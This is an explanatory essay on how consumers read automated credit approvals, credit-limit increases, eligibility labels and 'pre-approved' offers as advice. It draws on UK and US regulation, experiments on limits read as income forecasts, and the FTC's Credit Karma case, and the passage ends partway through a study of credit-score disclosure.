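# How people read automated approvals, scores and recommendations as advice

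## What an approval tests and what people take it to mean

Software now makes many decisions that affect people's money, such as whether a shop lets a customer pay in instalments, how high a credit limit is, and which portfolio an investment service proposes. An approval is a system's decision to grant a product or a limit, based on criteria the provider chooses. Customers often take it as a judgement that the product is right for them, a step called the suitability inference. How far that inference holds depends on what the system tested, which customers seldom know.

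Suppose a shopper is hesitating over a £600 sofa when the checkout offers to split the price into instalments. She types in her name, address and date of birth, and a few seconds later the screen shows the word "approved". She reasons that a professional lender has looked her up and concluded that she can afford the sofa, so she buys it.

The company may have tested any of four things, or several at once.

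| Term | The question about the shopper | Who loses if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthiness | Will she pay the lender back? | The lender, and she too if she defaults |
| Affordability | Can she pay without cutting essentials or borrowing elsewhere? | She does; the lender may lose nothing |
| Eligibility | Does she meet the stated conditions, such as age or residence? | The provider, which has dealt with someone its terms exclude |
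| Suitability | Does this purchase on these terms fit her needs, her finances and her tolerance for loss? | She does, and the provider may never find out |

Professionals use these words differently. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK, uses "creditworthiness" to cover both the risk of non-repayment and affordability. In the table, the word means only the risk to the lender, which the FCA calls credit risk.

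### Which questions a provider has reason to check

Lenders estimate whether they will be repaid because their business depends on it. Eligibility is also easy for them to check, and they set most of the conditions themselves. The FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017) distinguishes credit risk, a "lender-focused" test, from affordability, a "borrower-focused" one. The two often overlap, according to the paper, but some customers are profitable to lend to even though they cannot afford the loan. Without regulation, lenders have too little reason to turn these customers away, so the regulator steps in.

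Since November 2018, the FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* has required most consumer lenders to consider both the risk that a customer won't repay and the risk that repaying will harm her. The lender must ask whether she can keep up the payments without borrowing to do so, missing other bills or suffering significant harm to her finances. Providers of interest-free instalments at the checkout have had to run such checks only since July 2026. A lender may use less information for a small, cheap loan, and it may estimate a customer's essential spending from statistics about similar households unless it has reason to think hers is different. A lawful affordability check on a £600 sofa may therefore use very little information about the shopper herself.

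US card issuers must consider a customer's ability to pay before opening an account or raising a limit. A Boston Fed study of five large banks, *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, found that this requirement had not been a binding factor for limit increases. The legal duty to check is therefore weak evidence that issuers have refused anyone because of the check.

Almost no consumer lender has to test whether a loan suits the customer. FCA guidance says UK lenders may consider what the customer wants the money for, where appropriate, but they do not have to. The shopper decides for herself whether she needs a sofa or would do better to save for four months. In New Zealand, by contrast, the IFSO Scheme, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, explains in *Unaffordable and unsuitable lending* that firms should not sell people loans that do not suit their needs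 and objectives. An approval from a lender under that duty is better evidence that the loan suits the customer than an approval on a British checkout page, though the two would look the same on screen.

### Why the inference is partly reasonable

The shopper's inference is reasonable. Lenders lose money on defaults, and they know things she doesn't, chiefly what happened to thousands of similar borrowers. She may have no idea how often people in her line of work lose their jobs in a downturn. Debt advisers encourage the inference too. The charity StepChange tells borrowers that lenders will work out how much they can afford, and that a loan refused after such a check might have put them in hardship. Anyone who accepts this will naturally conclude that an approved loan won't put them in hardship.

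Evidence also suggests that whether a borrower will repay a loan is related to whether they can afford it. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2017), in *Preventing financial distress by predicting unaffordable consumer credit agreements*, followed 2.4 million people who had applied for payday loans in the UK. Applicants whom lenders rated as high credit risks were much more likely to run into financial distress afterwards, while those with low credit risk were not at a predictably high risk of it. This suggests that a lender that screens strictly for repayment also protects borrowers.

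Guttman-Kenney and Hunt measured distress from credit files, using missed payments and overdrafts beyond their limit, which a lender can see. Someone who paid on time by eating less would have shown no distress in the data, even though the researchers themselves count going without essentials as distress.

### How a good credit risk can be a bad loan

The inference from approval to affordability fails mainly because customers can keep up repayments by cutting back on essentials. The Centre for Responsible Credit, a British campaigning organisation, argued in April 2026 that some high-cost lenders depend on financially stretched customers who put credit payments ahead of essential spending because they need to keep their access to credit. It cites a Financial Ombudsman case about the card company Vanquis, in which the customer had between £58 and £119 of spare income a month. Vanquis set a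 £1,000 limit and later added £500, which called for reasonable repayments of around £50 a month. In a bad month that left about £8. The customer might well have kept up the payments, which would have made the lender's forecast correct.

Some lenders also earn more from people who stay in debt. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) uses records covering more than 70% of the US credit card market. Most card profits come from customers who carry a balance from month to month, and banks make the great majority of limit increases without a request from the customer. Customers carrying moderate debt were the most likely to receive one. The paper also models household borrowing when some people struggle with self-control. In the model, customers who carried little or no debt almost always gained from a higher limit, while those with moderate or high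 balances were often worse off. The finding that they were worse off depends on how the model treats temptation, so it is less certain than the findings from the records. Still, it suggests that a message saying "we've raised your limit" can be bad news for some of the customers who receive it.

Even a borrower who reasons perfectly about the lender's motives can be approved for a loan that is against their interest. In the model in Inderst (2009), *"Irresponsible Lending" with a Better Informed Lender*, the lender knows each household's chance of repaying, while the household knows only the average. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender advances £100 and asks for £150 back, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is two in three. The household gains £20 if it repays, because the purchase is worth £170 to it, and loses £60 if it defaults, so it needs a three in four chance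 of repaying for the loan to be worth taking. If its chance is between two in three and three in four, the lender approves the loan knowing that it is against the household's interest. The household accepts because approved borrowers gain on average. Inderst found that this happens when the lender has market power. When competition forces the lender to offer borrowers a better deal, the problem disappears, and the lender may even become too cautious.

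An approval can also be based on wrong or incomplete information. Guttman-Kenney and Hunt compared the files that two credit reference agencies held on the same people, and the recorded debts differed by 24% on average. Two New Zealand complaints involved lenders that knew too little about a customer's finances. In *Bank failed to check expenses before approving loan* (2025), the country's Banking Ombudsman Scheme described a borrower called Sheryl, whose application form left out the $80 a week she gave to her church. The bank did not make reasonable inquiries into her expenses. The IFSO Scheme dealt with a lender that had judged a loan affordable based on 33 hours of overtime a fortnight, without asking enough about whether the overtime would last. Both lenders had a legal duty to test affordability, and both approved loans after testing it poorly.

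### Mistaking the question and overweighting the answer

A customer can misjudge an approval in two ways. She can misunderstand what the provider tested, taking a forecast that she will repay as a finding that she can cope with the debt. Or she can understand the test but give its result too much weight.

People can easily mistake what an approval tests, since few know what the provider looked at. In an August 2025 survey of 2,199 US cardholders, nearly two-thirds had little or no understanding of how issuers decide on a credit limit increase, according to PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions*. PYMNTS also reported from the same research that 71% called limits important to their budgeting. A limit can matter to a budget without the cardholder misreading what it means, so these figures show only that there is room for the mistake.

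Interviews give more direct evidence of the mistake. For the FCA's *Consumer Credit Qualitative Research* (2014), Jigsaw Research spoke to 102 people who carried card balances or used overdrafts. Many saw a new credit limit as money to spend. Few wanted their card company to contact them about their debts, and they took its silence to mean that it approved of their situation. The silence fit at least as well with the company being content to collect the interest. About half admitted to being very worried about what they owed. Yet when they thought about other borrowers, the same people complained that card companies ran too few affordability checks, so they did not consistently believe that someone had looked after the borrower. Because Jigsaw recruited people with balances, its sample cannot show how common these views are among cardholders in general. Some borrowers go further and read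 a limit as a forecast of their own income, an idea that *The Effect of Credit on Spending Decisions* put forward and that a trial at a Chinese bank later examined.

Overweighting the answer calls for arithmetic. Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of mind: start with how likely something was before the evidence, then ask how much more often the evidence turns up when it is true than when it is false. All the numbers that follow are invented. Say that 60% of shoppers like ours would cope with the payments. The provider approves 80% of those who would cope and 70% of those who would not. Then

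P(cope | approved) = (0.60 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.48 / 0.76 ≈ 0.63

Her chance of repaying without struggling was 60% before the approval and is about 63% after it. Of 1,000 such shoppers, the provider approves 760, and 280 of those approved will struggle. The approval adds little information because the provider approves most shoppers. A test of repayment alone tends to do this, because it also passes people who repay by going without things they need.

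If the provider runs a stricter check that approves 85% of those who would cope and only 40% of those who would not, the same calculation gives an approved shopper a 0.51 / 0.67, or about 76%, chance of coping. That is an improvement, but roughly one approved shopper in four would still get into trouble. Neither check justifies a shopper feeling 95% sure that she will manage. To justify that confidence from a starting point of 60%, a check that approves 85% of those who would cope could approve only about 7% of those who would not. The FCA warned in 2017 that no lender can get near perfection, because cutting out the last unaffordable loans means refusing many people who would have been fine.

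A shopper's chance of coping after an approval depends as much on her chance beforehand as on the check. If it was 30%, it rises to about 33% after she passes the loose check and 48% after the strict one, so even after the strict check she is slightly more likely to struggle than to manage if she goes ahead. A shopper who was already 94% sure before she clicked, perhaps because she knows a pay rise is coming, can reasonably be about 95% sure afterwards. Her confidence may be misplaced, but the approval did not cause it, so any measure of misplaced trust has to record what people believed beforehand.

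### Offers and defaults read as recommendations

People draw this kind of conclusion well outside lending. They often stay with a default, the option that applies if they do nothing, partly out of inertia. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein report four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that people also stay because a default can reveal the attitude of whoever set it, so they treat it as the recommended course.

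The finding held up in *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication of three of the studies with 602 Americans. People who were more willing to donate their own organs were more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment should be the default. Participants who were shown a default inferred the policymaker's preference from it. A newly added group that saw no default also drew conclusions about the policymaker's views. Participants saw a default of not enrolling as much like having no default, but saw automatic enrolment as different. If that carries over to finance, a ready-made "yes" would look much more like advice than a blank form does.

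Some respondents in Jigsaw's interviews had received credit card applications with their details already filled in, needing only a signature. They assumed that acceptance was a formality, and this slightly boosted the self-esteem of people on low incomes who had expected a refusal. The researchers remarked that such a form almost amounts to asking people to opt out of having a credit card.

A default is the same for everybody, while an approval comes after the customer has handed over her details and looks like a verdict on her in particular. That probably makes people more inclined to read an approval as advice. The lender gains from approving her, which should weaken that tendency, but the experiments on organ donation and pensions did not test that conflict of interest.

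Not every default is a recommendation, either. Margaret Neale of Stanford and three colleagues tested the assumption that people who want to influence others will set defaults to suit their aims, and found that it was wrong (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). Many defaults may have been set without any thought, and a customer who takes one of these as considered advice assumes the provider has an opinion that it never formed.

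## Credit limits read as a forecast of income

A credit limit is the most that a card company will let a customer owe at one time. Many customers who never come near their limit still spend more when the company raises it, though they have no obvious reason to. One explanation is that they read the company's decision about how much to lend as a forecast that their income will rise.

### The first experiments

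Dilip Soman and Amar Cheema proposed in *The Effect of Credit on Spending Decisions* (2002) that people read a credit limit as a forecast of their income. Borrowing makes sense for people whose income will grow, since they can repay out of the higher income. To know how much to borrow, they would have to forecast their earnings over decades, which few people can do. A lender's limit looks like a professional's forecast of those earnings. Soman and Cheema therefore expected larger limits to make people more willing to spend, but only if those people believed that the lender had a good way of judging their prospects. They called this belief the credibility of the limit.

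In one experiment, 90 students imagined that they had just graduated, took home $3,000 a month and wanted a computer on sale for $3,000. Some had a credit limit of $2,000 and others $5,000. Some read that the credit union had based the limit on a forecast of their earnings, which a panel of financial experts had made from extensive data. Others read that the credit union had set it by putting their wages and credit record into a simple formula that was "probably not very scientific", and others read no explanation.

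The students rated how likely they were to buy on a nine-point scale. Those who had read about the formula averaged 3.57, and the size of the limit made no difference to their ratings. The rest averaged 5.82 and gave higher ratings when the limit was higher. The students given no explanation are the most informative group, because real cardholders seldom get one. They responded much like the students who believed that experts had studied their prospects.

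In the next study, undergraduates and older adults imagined a career in a foreign country and saw a table of the salary they could expect at each age. They estimated how far their own salary would differ from the table. Undergraduates with a low credit limit expected to beat it by about 1%, and those with a high limit by about 10%. The undergraduates were also keener to buy a sports car when they had a high limit and a modest career ahead than when they had a low limit and a better career ahead. The limit had little effect on the older adults, who were 35 on average, had more experience of credit and had less faith in limits as a guide to earnings.

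A higher limit also gives people more money to spend, which could explain the results without any inference about income. To test this, Soman and Cheema gave 100 people the same imaginary savings but let the group with the higher limit access less of them. That group had $8,000 available in savings and credit, compared with $9,000 for the lower-limit group, but was still more willing to buy a $7,000 home theatre system.

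These are small studies of imaginary purchases, and the wording of the computer experiment came close to telling students to ignore the limit. The authors found a similar pattern in a 1998 survey of 4,295 American households, where limits and card balances were less strongly related among older and better-educated people. But people who expect to borrow a lot may also look for high limits, so the survey cannot show whether higher limits led people to borrow more.

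The students' inference had little basis in how lenders worked at the time. A loan officer and a bank's chief financial officer told Soman and Cheema that banks had no elaborate or standard method for setting limits. Lenders mostly looked at how people had handled credit in the past, and Soman and Cheema found no explicit use of income forecasts. They objected to lenders telling customers they "deserve" a higher limit, because customers could take this to mean their prospects had improved.

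### A trial with real customers

Xiao Yin, an economist at University College London, studied how customers of one of China's ten largest banks responded to credit limit increases. Yin's article *Learning in the Limit*, in the *Journal of Finance*, attributes about 30% of the extra spending that follows an increase to higher income expectations. Among customers who were not short of funds, the share is about two-thirds. More credit should matter least to these customers, so it makes sense that beliefs explain more of their extra spending.

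Earlier versions of the work give more detail and somewhat different numbers. In a draft of *Learning in the Limit*, Yin (2024) describes a trial from the summer of 2023. The bank's usual credit scoring had picked out about 50,000 customers for a higher limit and fixed the size of each increase. The trial covered 17,000 of them. The bank made a randomly chosen control group wait 12 months for the increase. It raised the limits of the rest of the trial group on 3 July and told them by text message.

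Some of these customers received only the bank's ordinary notice. Others also read that the bank had picked them at random from customers with a good credit record. The average increase was about 11,800 yuan in every group, roughly a tenth of a customer's annual income. Any difference between the two groups with higher limits should therefore come from the message.

The table compares each group with the customers who were still waiting, using figures from the 2024 draft.

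| Change per yuan of extra limit | Ordinary notice | Notice that mentioned random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Spending over six months | +0.37 | +0.23 |
| Interest-bearing debt over six months | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Income expected over the next year | +0.38 | +0.08 (no clear difference from zero) |

For an average credit limit increase, customers with the ordinary notice spent about 4,300 yuan more over six months than the control group and expected to earn about 4,500 yuan more over the next year. Those who had read about random selection spent about 2,700 yuan more and expected to earn about 900 yuan more, though chance could easily produce the 900 yuan difference.

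The customers with the ordinary notice expected to earn more in the same job and were slightly less worried about losing it. They did not plan to work longer hours, and did not expect to miss more payments or run down their savings. About 45% of them lowered their income forecast or left it alone, so large increases among the others produced most of the average change.

Customers whose pay had not varied over the previous year did not treat the credit limit as a forecast of their income. Their expectations did not change, and the wording of the message made no clear difference to their spending. The effect came from customers with uneven incomes, which fits the idea that people look to the bank's decision for information they lack.

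Some customers might have exaggerated their prospects to look like better borrowers, because the survey reached them through the bank. Yin told them that the bank would not analyse their answers and that the answers would not affect their credit terms. Customers who used only other banks' credit cards had less reason to impress this bank, and their expectations showed much the same change.

The customers in this trial were about 38 on average, slightly older than the experienced adults who largely ignored the limit in the 2002 experiment. Age and experience of credit may therefore protect people less in real life than they did in that experiment.

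### Was the forecast right?

Yin models what customers did as rational learning. The customer starts with her own forecast of her income and moves it towards the one she thinks the bank has made:

new forecast = old forecast + κ × (bank's forecast, as she sees it − old forecast)

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. It equals the variance of the customer's own forecast divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the bank's. The less sure she is of her own forecast compared with the bank's, the further she moves toward the bank's. When the researcher asked customers what a higher limit meant, they thought, on average, that each extra yuan of limit meant the bank expected them to earn 0.81 yuan more. They raised their own forecasts by 0.38 yuan for each extra yuan of limit, so κ was about 0.38/0.81, or 0.47, and they moved roughly halfway to what they believed the bank expected.

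The model assumes that customers correctly guess how the bank turns its forecasts into limits. That is a demanding assumption because, as Yin points out, a bank might raise the limit of someone whose income it expects to fall, knowing she will borrow more and pay more interest. A customer who understood such a rule would respond to a higher limit by lowering her forecast of her own income.

The best test of whether customers guessed correctly is an earlier trial at a large Chinese bank in spring 2020, reported in *Credit Supply and Household Debt Decisions* (Yin, 2023). In this trial, customers could accept or decline an increase in their credit limit, while the control group waited six months for its offer. For each extra dollar of credit they were offered, customers expected to earn about 40 cents more over the next six months. Their actual income was no higher than the control group's.

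The customers may have been right to read a higher limit as a forecast of their income. Deniz Aydin, who ran a similar randomised trial in Turkey, had argued that limit increases carry no information for a rational customer, because incomes in his two groups were equal. Yin disagreed, with good reason. The bank had chosen everyone in the trial by the same method, and chance then decided who heard about it first. Both groups therefore had the same prospects, and hearing the bank's opinion would not change what anyone earned unless it led them to work more or less. We would therefore expect equal incomes even if the increases did carry information about future income.

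In both groups, customers for whom the bank planned larger increases went on to earn more, by about 31 cents over six months for each extra dollar of planned increase. Customers had not anticipated this, since their income forecasts before the offer were not clearly related to the size of the planned increase. The offer therefore contained information about their future income, and they were right to pay attention to it.

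Customers read too much into the increase, however. They raised their income forecasts by about 40 cents per dollar of limit, when the size of the increase would have justified 31 cents. The two figures come from different comparisons, so the gap between them only roughly measures the error. When asked what the bank believed, customers put the figure at 86 cents. Yin concluded that they were learning sensibly from a mistaken idea of how the bank set limits.

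Among customers who accepted the offer, each extra $1,000 of limit raised the share who fell 60 days behind on their debt by 0.17 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.44% before the trial. The increase disappeared once Yin accounted for the change in expected income, which suggests that customers' excessive optimism about their income caused it. Customers may not learn from this mistake, because banks seldom raise a given customer's limit and incomes change for many other reasons. A customer who doesn't get the pay rise she expected is unlikely to connect her disappointment with the bank's text message.

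In the 2024 draft, customers with the ordinary notice also became more optimistic about China's economy, expecting faster growth and lower unemployment. Yin thinks they read the limit as news about the economy. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on expected income. Customers who were unsure about the economy raised their income forecasts by 0.45 yuan per yuan of limit and confident customers by 0.20, but the margins of error are so wide that the two groups may not have differed. If customers do read limits this way, they could be badly misled. In American data, fast growth in credit limits coincided with high income expectations and was followed by weaker economic growth.

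### What the random-selection notice can prove

A randomly chosen group of customers read that they had been lucky, and their limits rose by about as much as the other group's. The extra sentence therefore very likely reduced spending, from 0.37 to 0.23 yuan per yuan of limit. The reason is less certain. A customer who learns that her bank picks people at random might also suspect an experiment, feel less flattered or expect the bank to take the increase back. Yin checked the last possibility by asking customers what limits they expected in one year and in five years, and found no clear change, but the answers varied too much to rule out a large one.

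The notice stopped customers from reading too much into the increase, but those who took it literally may have ignored some real information. Chance had decided who received the increase that July, but the bank's scoring had selected everyone in the trial and set the amounts. In the 2020 trial, those amounts did help to predict income.

Wording also made a difference. Yin's (2022) entry in a public register of trials, *Learning in the Limit*, gives the notice that a random 15% of customers read in 2020. It said that banks "often randomly select some people" for a change in limit, to test their business strategies. The notice reduced the rise in expected income by about 20 cents per dollar, but customers who accepted the offer still expected to earn about 28 cents more for each extra dollar of credit. A customer who reads a general remark about banks can still believe that she earned her own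 increase, whereas the 2023 notice was about her in particular.

Even customers who got the stronger notice, which said they had been picked at random, spent 0.23 yuan for each yuan of extra limit, or 63% of what the others spent. Some had probably wanted to borrow more and now could. Others may have felt safer spending their savings because they could use the card in an emergency. So if a bank corrected its customers' beliefs about a limit increase, they would still spend and borrow more.

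About 30% of customers in the 2020 trial turned the increase down, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the credit itself. Their limits didn't change, but they still raised their income forecasts by 24 cents for each dollar offered and spent about 15 cents more. After Yin accounted for the change in their expectations, no clear effect on their spending remained. This result depends partly on predicting which customers in the control group would have declined, not on randomisation alone. The predictions were correct for 87% of the customers for whom Yin could check them.

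Neither trial measured whether customers thought the higher limit was right for them. Both measured beliefs about income, which are only indirect evidence of that. A customer who expects to earn more will probably find the same debt easier to justify, and the rise in spending suggests that many did. But a customer could also keep the same income forecast and still take the higher limit as a sign that she can afford more debt, and these surveys would not have detected that.

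### How far this carries over to other countries

In Aydin's trial in Turkey, as Yin reports it, customers borrowed an extra 0.16 for each unit of extra credit limit over nine months, close to the 0.15 over six months in China. Unlike the Chinese customers in 2020, they did not fall behind on payments significantly more often. The similar borrowing suggests the size of the Chinese response was not unusual. It does not show that Turkish customers also read higher limits as a forecast of higher income, since people can borrow more for other reasons.

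There is some evidence that people in the United States read a higher credit limit as a sign that their income will grow, but it comes only from hypothetical increases. Yin asked nearly 700 employed cardholders to suppose that their bank had raised their limit by between 10% and 30%. For each 10% increase in the limit, they expected their income to grow by about 2.3% more over the next year and their spending by about 1.9% more. A second group imagined that the bank had chosen them at random, and neither figure differed clearly from zero in that group. The survey is too small to be conclusive, since the gap in expected income between the groups is about 1.6 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

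An American who reads her credit limit as a forecast of her income might point to the ability-to-pay rule for card issuers. The Boston Fed study found that the rule hardly held back limit increases, but Raveendranathan and Stefanidis (2025), in *The Unprecedented Fall in U.S. Revolving Credit*, used a model of the card market and attributed 54–60% of the fall in revolving credit after 2009 to the rule.

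These findings may be compatible. A rule could keep some people's initial limits low but rarely stop a bank from raising the limit of an existing customer it wants to lend more to. In that case, an American could learn a little about her finances from her first limit and almost nothing from a later increase. Even if the rule were strict, she could infer only that the issuer had considered whether she could pay, because it would not have to predict a pay rise.

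Bord and colleagues report that US card companies frequently use machine learning to decide on later increases in credit limits. The companies prefer customers with moderate debts, so a cardholder who takes an increase as a sign that her pay will rise may have received it because she carries a balance and pays interest on it.

One possible safeguard is to require lenders to get a customer's explicit consent before raising her limit. Cui and Smith (2026), in *Adverse Selection and Learning in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied such a rule. Riskier borrowers were more likely to consent, and they then used more of their credit and defaulted more often. Lenders responded by offering smaller increases more frequently.

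A consent rule lets customers refuse debt they do not want, but it does not stop them from drawing conclusions from the offer. The Chinese customers who declined their increases in 2020 still became more optimistic. If lenders make more offers under a consent rule, customers will have more occasions to mistake an offer for good news about their earnings.

### Whether it matters that an algorithm decided

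Customers might read less into a credit limit if they knew that software had set it. The nearest test is the computer experiment from 2002, in which students ignored a limit that came from a simple formula and responded to one that came from a panel of experts. The students may have been reacting to poor evidence rather than to the lack of human judgement, because the two descriptions also differed in several other ways. The experts used more data and set out to forecast earnings, while the formula used current wages and a few credit indices, and the students read that it was probably unscientific.

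If a bank says its system has learned from millions of customers, people might trust the system's forecast more than a loan officer's, because no loan officer has seen so many cases. To find out, a researcher would have to offer people the same limit, based on the same information, and vary only whether a person or a program had made the decision. Soman and Cheema did not make this comparison. The Chinese trials varied whether customers thought they had been selected by chance, which doesn't settle the question because a lottery, unlike an algorithm, can't take a customer's prospects into account.

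It would help a customer more to know what the algorithm predicts. A higher limit is a reason to expect to earn a little more if the algorithm forecasts her income, but not if it forecasts how much interest she will pay, however accurately.

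## Eligibility checkers, credit scores and "pre-approved" offers

An eligibility checker gives a customer an answer before any lender has made a decision, whereas a notice that her credit limit has gone up reports a decision already made. The checker compares stored data about her, such as her credit record and income, with the rules of a lender or a public agency, and returns a label or a rough probability. The lender makes the full decision after she has applied and it has verified her details.

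Checking eligibility before applying for a credit card is worthwhile because, in the United States, an application usually leaves a "hard inquiry" on the applicant's credit report, which can temporarily lower her credit score. Someone who learns that she would probably be rejected can skip the application. But a checker assesses only eligibility, and a customer may mistake a likely acceptance for a certain one or think it means the card would be good for her. There is far more evidence about the first mistake than about the second.

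### What the labels rest on

Credit Karma, an American company, shows its members free credit scores and earns money when one of them gets a card or loan through its site. It has used several labels for its offers. The table combines the company's current explanation with an undated help text that appears under its name.

| Label | What it rests on | Why the lender may still refuse |
|---|---|---|
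| Pre-approved (older) | The member meets the lender's criteria for such an offer | She fails the lender's eligibility screen or its full review |
| Pre-qualified (older, personal loans) | The lender has looked at her record in a way that does not affect her score | The lender has not yet verified her income |
| Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair or Poor | Her credit profile compared with those of members who got the same product | The lender applies rules that the comparison misses |
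| Outstanding (current) | The lender's own criteria | The full review turns up something new |

A comparison with successful applicants is good evidence only if unsuccessful applicants looked different. Credit Karma gives the example of the bank Chase, which has an unofficial rule that it may refuse anyone who has opened five or more cards in the past 24 months. A member with a spotless record and five new cards could closely resemble the people Chase accepts and still be refused. Credit Karma's explanation also gives no percentages for the labels, so a member cannot tell how much better "Excellent" is than "Very Good".

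### The case over "pre-approved" cards

The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022) accused Credit Karma of misleading its members with "pre-approved" offers between February 2018 and April 2021. During that period, the company sent members emails with subject lines such as "You're pre-approved for this Amex Card" and showed similar offers on its website and in its app. Credit Karma held more than 2,500 pieces of data on each member, so a member could reasonably think that somebody had checked whether they qualified.

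According to the FTC, the card companies had not approved these people. One company told the agency that it did not "preapprove, prequalify, or preselect" anyone for offers through Credit Karma. Somewhat in contrast, a footnote in the American Express emails stated that the member had met certain criteria set by American Express. The footnote, which appeared more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link, also stated that approval was not guaranteed.

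Some emails also said that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. That figure may have come from the older help text, which put the chance at about 90% for members who applied and also passed the lender's eligibility screen, a condition the emails left out. The screen could rule out people whom the lender had refused in the previous 90 days, or who already had as many accounts as it allowed.

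For many of the offers, lenders refused almost a third of the "pre-approved" people who applied. In some instances they refused roughly a quarter of applicants for reasons such as a short credit history, a bankruptcy or an old debt that a lender had written off. Suppose that a quarter of applicants failed the screen and that lenders approved 90% of the rest:

P(approved) = P(passes the screen) × P(approved | passes the screen) = 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68

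Lenders would then have refused about 32% of applicants. This may match the FTC's figures only by coincidence, because they cover different sets of offers and the FTC did not say that the refused quarter had failed this particular screen. But the calculation shows how a 90% figure could be right for the people it described even though it was wrong for almost everybody who read it.

The label carried some information. Credit Karma cites a national approval rate of 36% for general-purpose credit cards in 2020, while lenders approved about two-thirds of "pre-approved" applicants for the offers that the FTC criticised. The comparison is rough because the two groups of applicants differ in other ways. Members were probably right if they took "pre-approved" to mean "more likely than most to get this card", but those who took it literally and applied had about a one in three chance of being refused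 and having a hard inquiry on their record.

### What a click test shows about belief

Credit Karma had run an A/B test in which it showed some members the wording "pre-approved" and others a claim that their odds were "Excellent". Members clicked more often on "pre-approved". In internal documents, the company attributed the increase to the "certainty" that the wording gave people. Its size is blacked out in the published complaint.

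The test shows that the wording changed what members did, but there are several possible explanations. A member might have thought that "pre-approved" meant a 95% chance of approval and "Excellent" an 80% chance. She might have thought the card was already hers, or just noticed the word "Congrats!" in her inbox. The company could have distinguished these explanations by asking members how likely they thought approval was and comparing their answers with lenders' decisions. The clicks are even weaker evidence of whether members thought the card suited them, since people also click to find out more.

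People's surprise at a refusal is better evidence of what they had believed. Credit Karma's training materials for customer service staff listed "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer" as a common issue, followed by "How is that possible?!?!?!" Someone who had expected a one in ten chance of refusal would be disappointed but would hardly ask how it could happen. One of the company's support staff agreed with a customer that "pre-approved" ought to mean approved, and said that if a member only had a good chance, "we should call it that".

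Readers who commented on an FTC blog post were surprised to be refused after receiving "pre-approved" offers. One wrote that the offers "built me up to believe that I would be approved". Another asked whether she had been pre-approved only for the opportunity to apply. Several had stopped believing the offers after repeated refusals, so some people do learn to discount the label, though only after a few hard inquiries. These commenters chose to write in, and many hoped for compensation, so their comments cannot show how many people believed the offers meant approval.

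Complaints are a poor guide to that as well. The FTC received about 30 complaints about the offers in the five years before it announced the case and nearly 900 in the five months after. The news mentioned money, which gave people a reason to write. Many of them probably also learned from it that they had not been refused because of their own mistake.

### The settlement and the labels that followed

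The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, issued in January 2023, bars Credit Karma for 20 years from making claims about approval, pre-approval or a customer's odds unless they are not misleading and the company has a reasonable basis for them. The company paid $3 million and must keep records of its A/B tests and other customer research. The order covers only claims about getting a product, so Credit Karma could comply fully and still recommend a card that leaves the customer worse off.

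The FTC notified 497,425 people who might have been eligible for a payment. About a tenth of that number made a valid claim, and the FTC sent 50,994 people more than $2.5 million in total, or about $50 each.

Credit Karma settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. Its chief legal officer said in *FTC Agreement Allows Company to Maintain Focus on Helping Members* (2022) that the company fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had settled to avoid disruption. The company said it had used the term "pre-approved" for only a small subset of its offers and had stopped in April 2021. It also argued that its interests match its members' because it gets paid only when a lender approves them.

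Being paid only for approvals discourages a company from sending hopeless cases to lenders, but the company can still gain by making borderline applicants too confident. In an invented example, 1,000 members see an offer with "Excellent" odds, 50 apply and the lender approves 40. When the same offer is labelled "pre-approved", 80 apply and the lender approves 56. The company earns 16 more payments, while the number of people with a refusal and a hard inquiry rises from 10 to 24.

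Payment on approval also gives the company no reason to care whether the product suits the member. Yet Credit Karma's wording blurs the difference between approval and suitability. Its 2022 statement described its mission as helping members "find the financial products that are right for them", and its current explanation says Approval Odds show which offers may be a "good fit" for a member's credit profile. A good fit for a credit profile means that the lender will probably accept the member, but she could easily read the phrase as advice.

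Some newer offers include compensation for applicants who are turned down. If a lender refuses a member a personal loan labelled "Karma Guarantee", or offers worse terms, Credit Karma pays the member $50. It also promises a payment when members are refused certain cards. This gives the company a reason not to overstate the odds. The name could still mislead, though, and Credit Karma explains in small print that the label does not guarantee approval.

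There is little evidence on whether members understand the newer labels better. In September 2022, a reader commented on an FTC page that they had been refused that year despite an "Outstanding" rating. A single refusal cannot show that the label was wrong, because even if lenders approved 95% of applicants with that rating, they would still refuse one in 20. Outsiders could judge the labels only if Credit Karma published the share of applicants approved under each one, along with a survey of what members think each one means.

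### How people read their own credit scores

Many banks and apps now show customers their credit score, a number that lenders use to predict whether they will repay a loan. Lenders in the United States commonly use the FICO Score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates from payment history, outstanding debt, length of credit history, the mix of credit and recent applications. The score does not include income or savings, so a person with a high score may still get into financial difficulty after missing one pay cheque.

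The best evidence on what people do with their score comes from a field experiment with 406,994 customers of the student lender Sallie Mae, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019). From June 2015 all of them could see their score on the lender's website, next to a scale and two reasons for the result. The researchers randomly chose about 90% of customers to receive emails telling them the score was available, mostly once a quarter for two years, while the rest received none. The emails did not contain the score.

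After a year, customers who got the emails were about 8 percentage points more likely to have looked at their score. The share with a payment at least 30 days late was 0.7 percentage points lower than the control group's 17.5%, and their average score was 0.7 points higher. Most customers never looked, so the effect on those who did was larger than these averages. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that people who looked because of the emails were 9 percentage points less likely to have a late payment, assuming the emails changed behaviour only by getting people to look.

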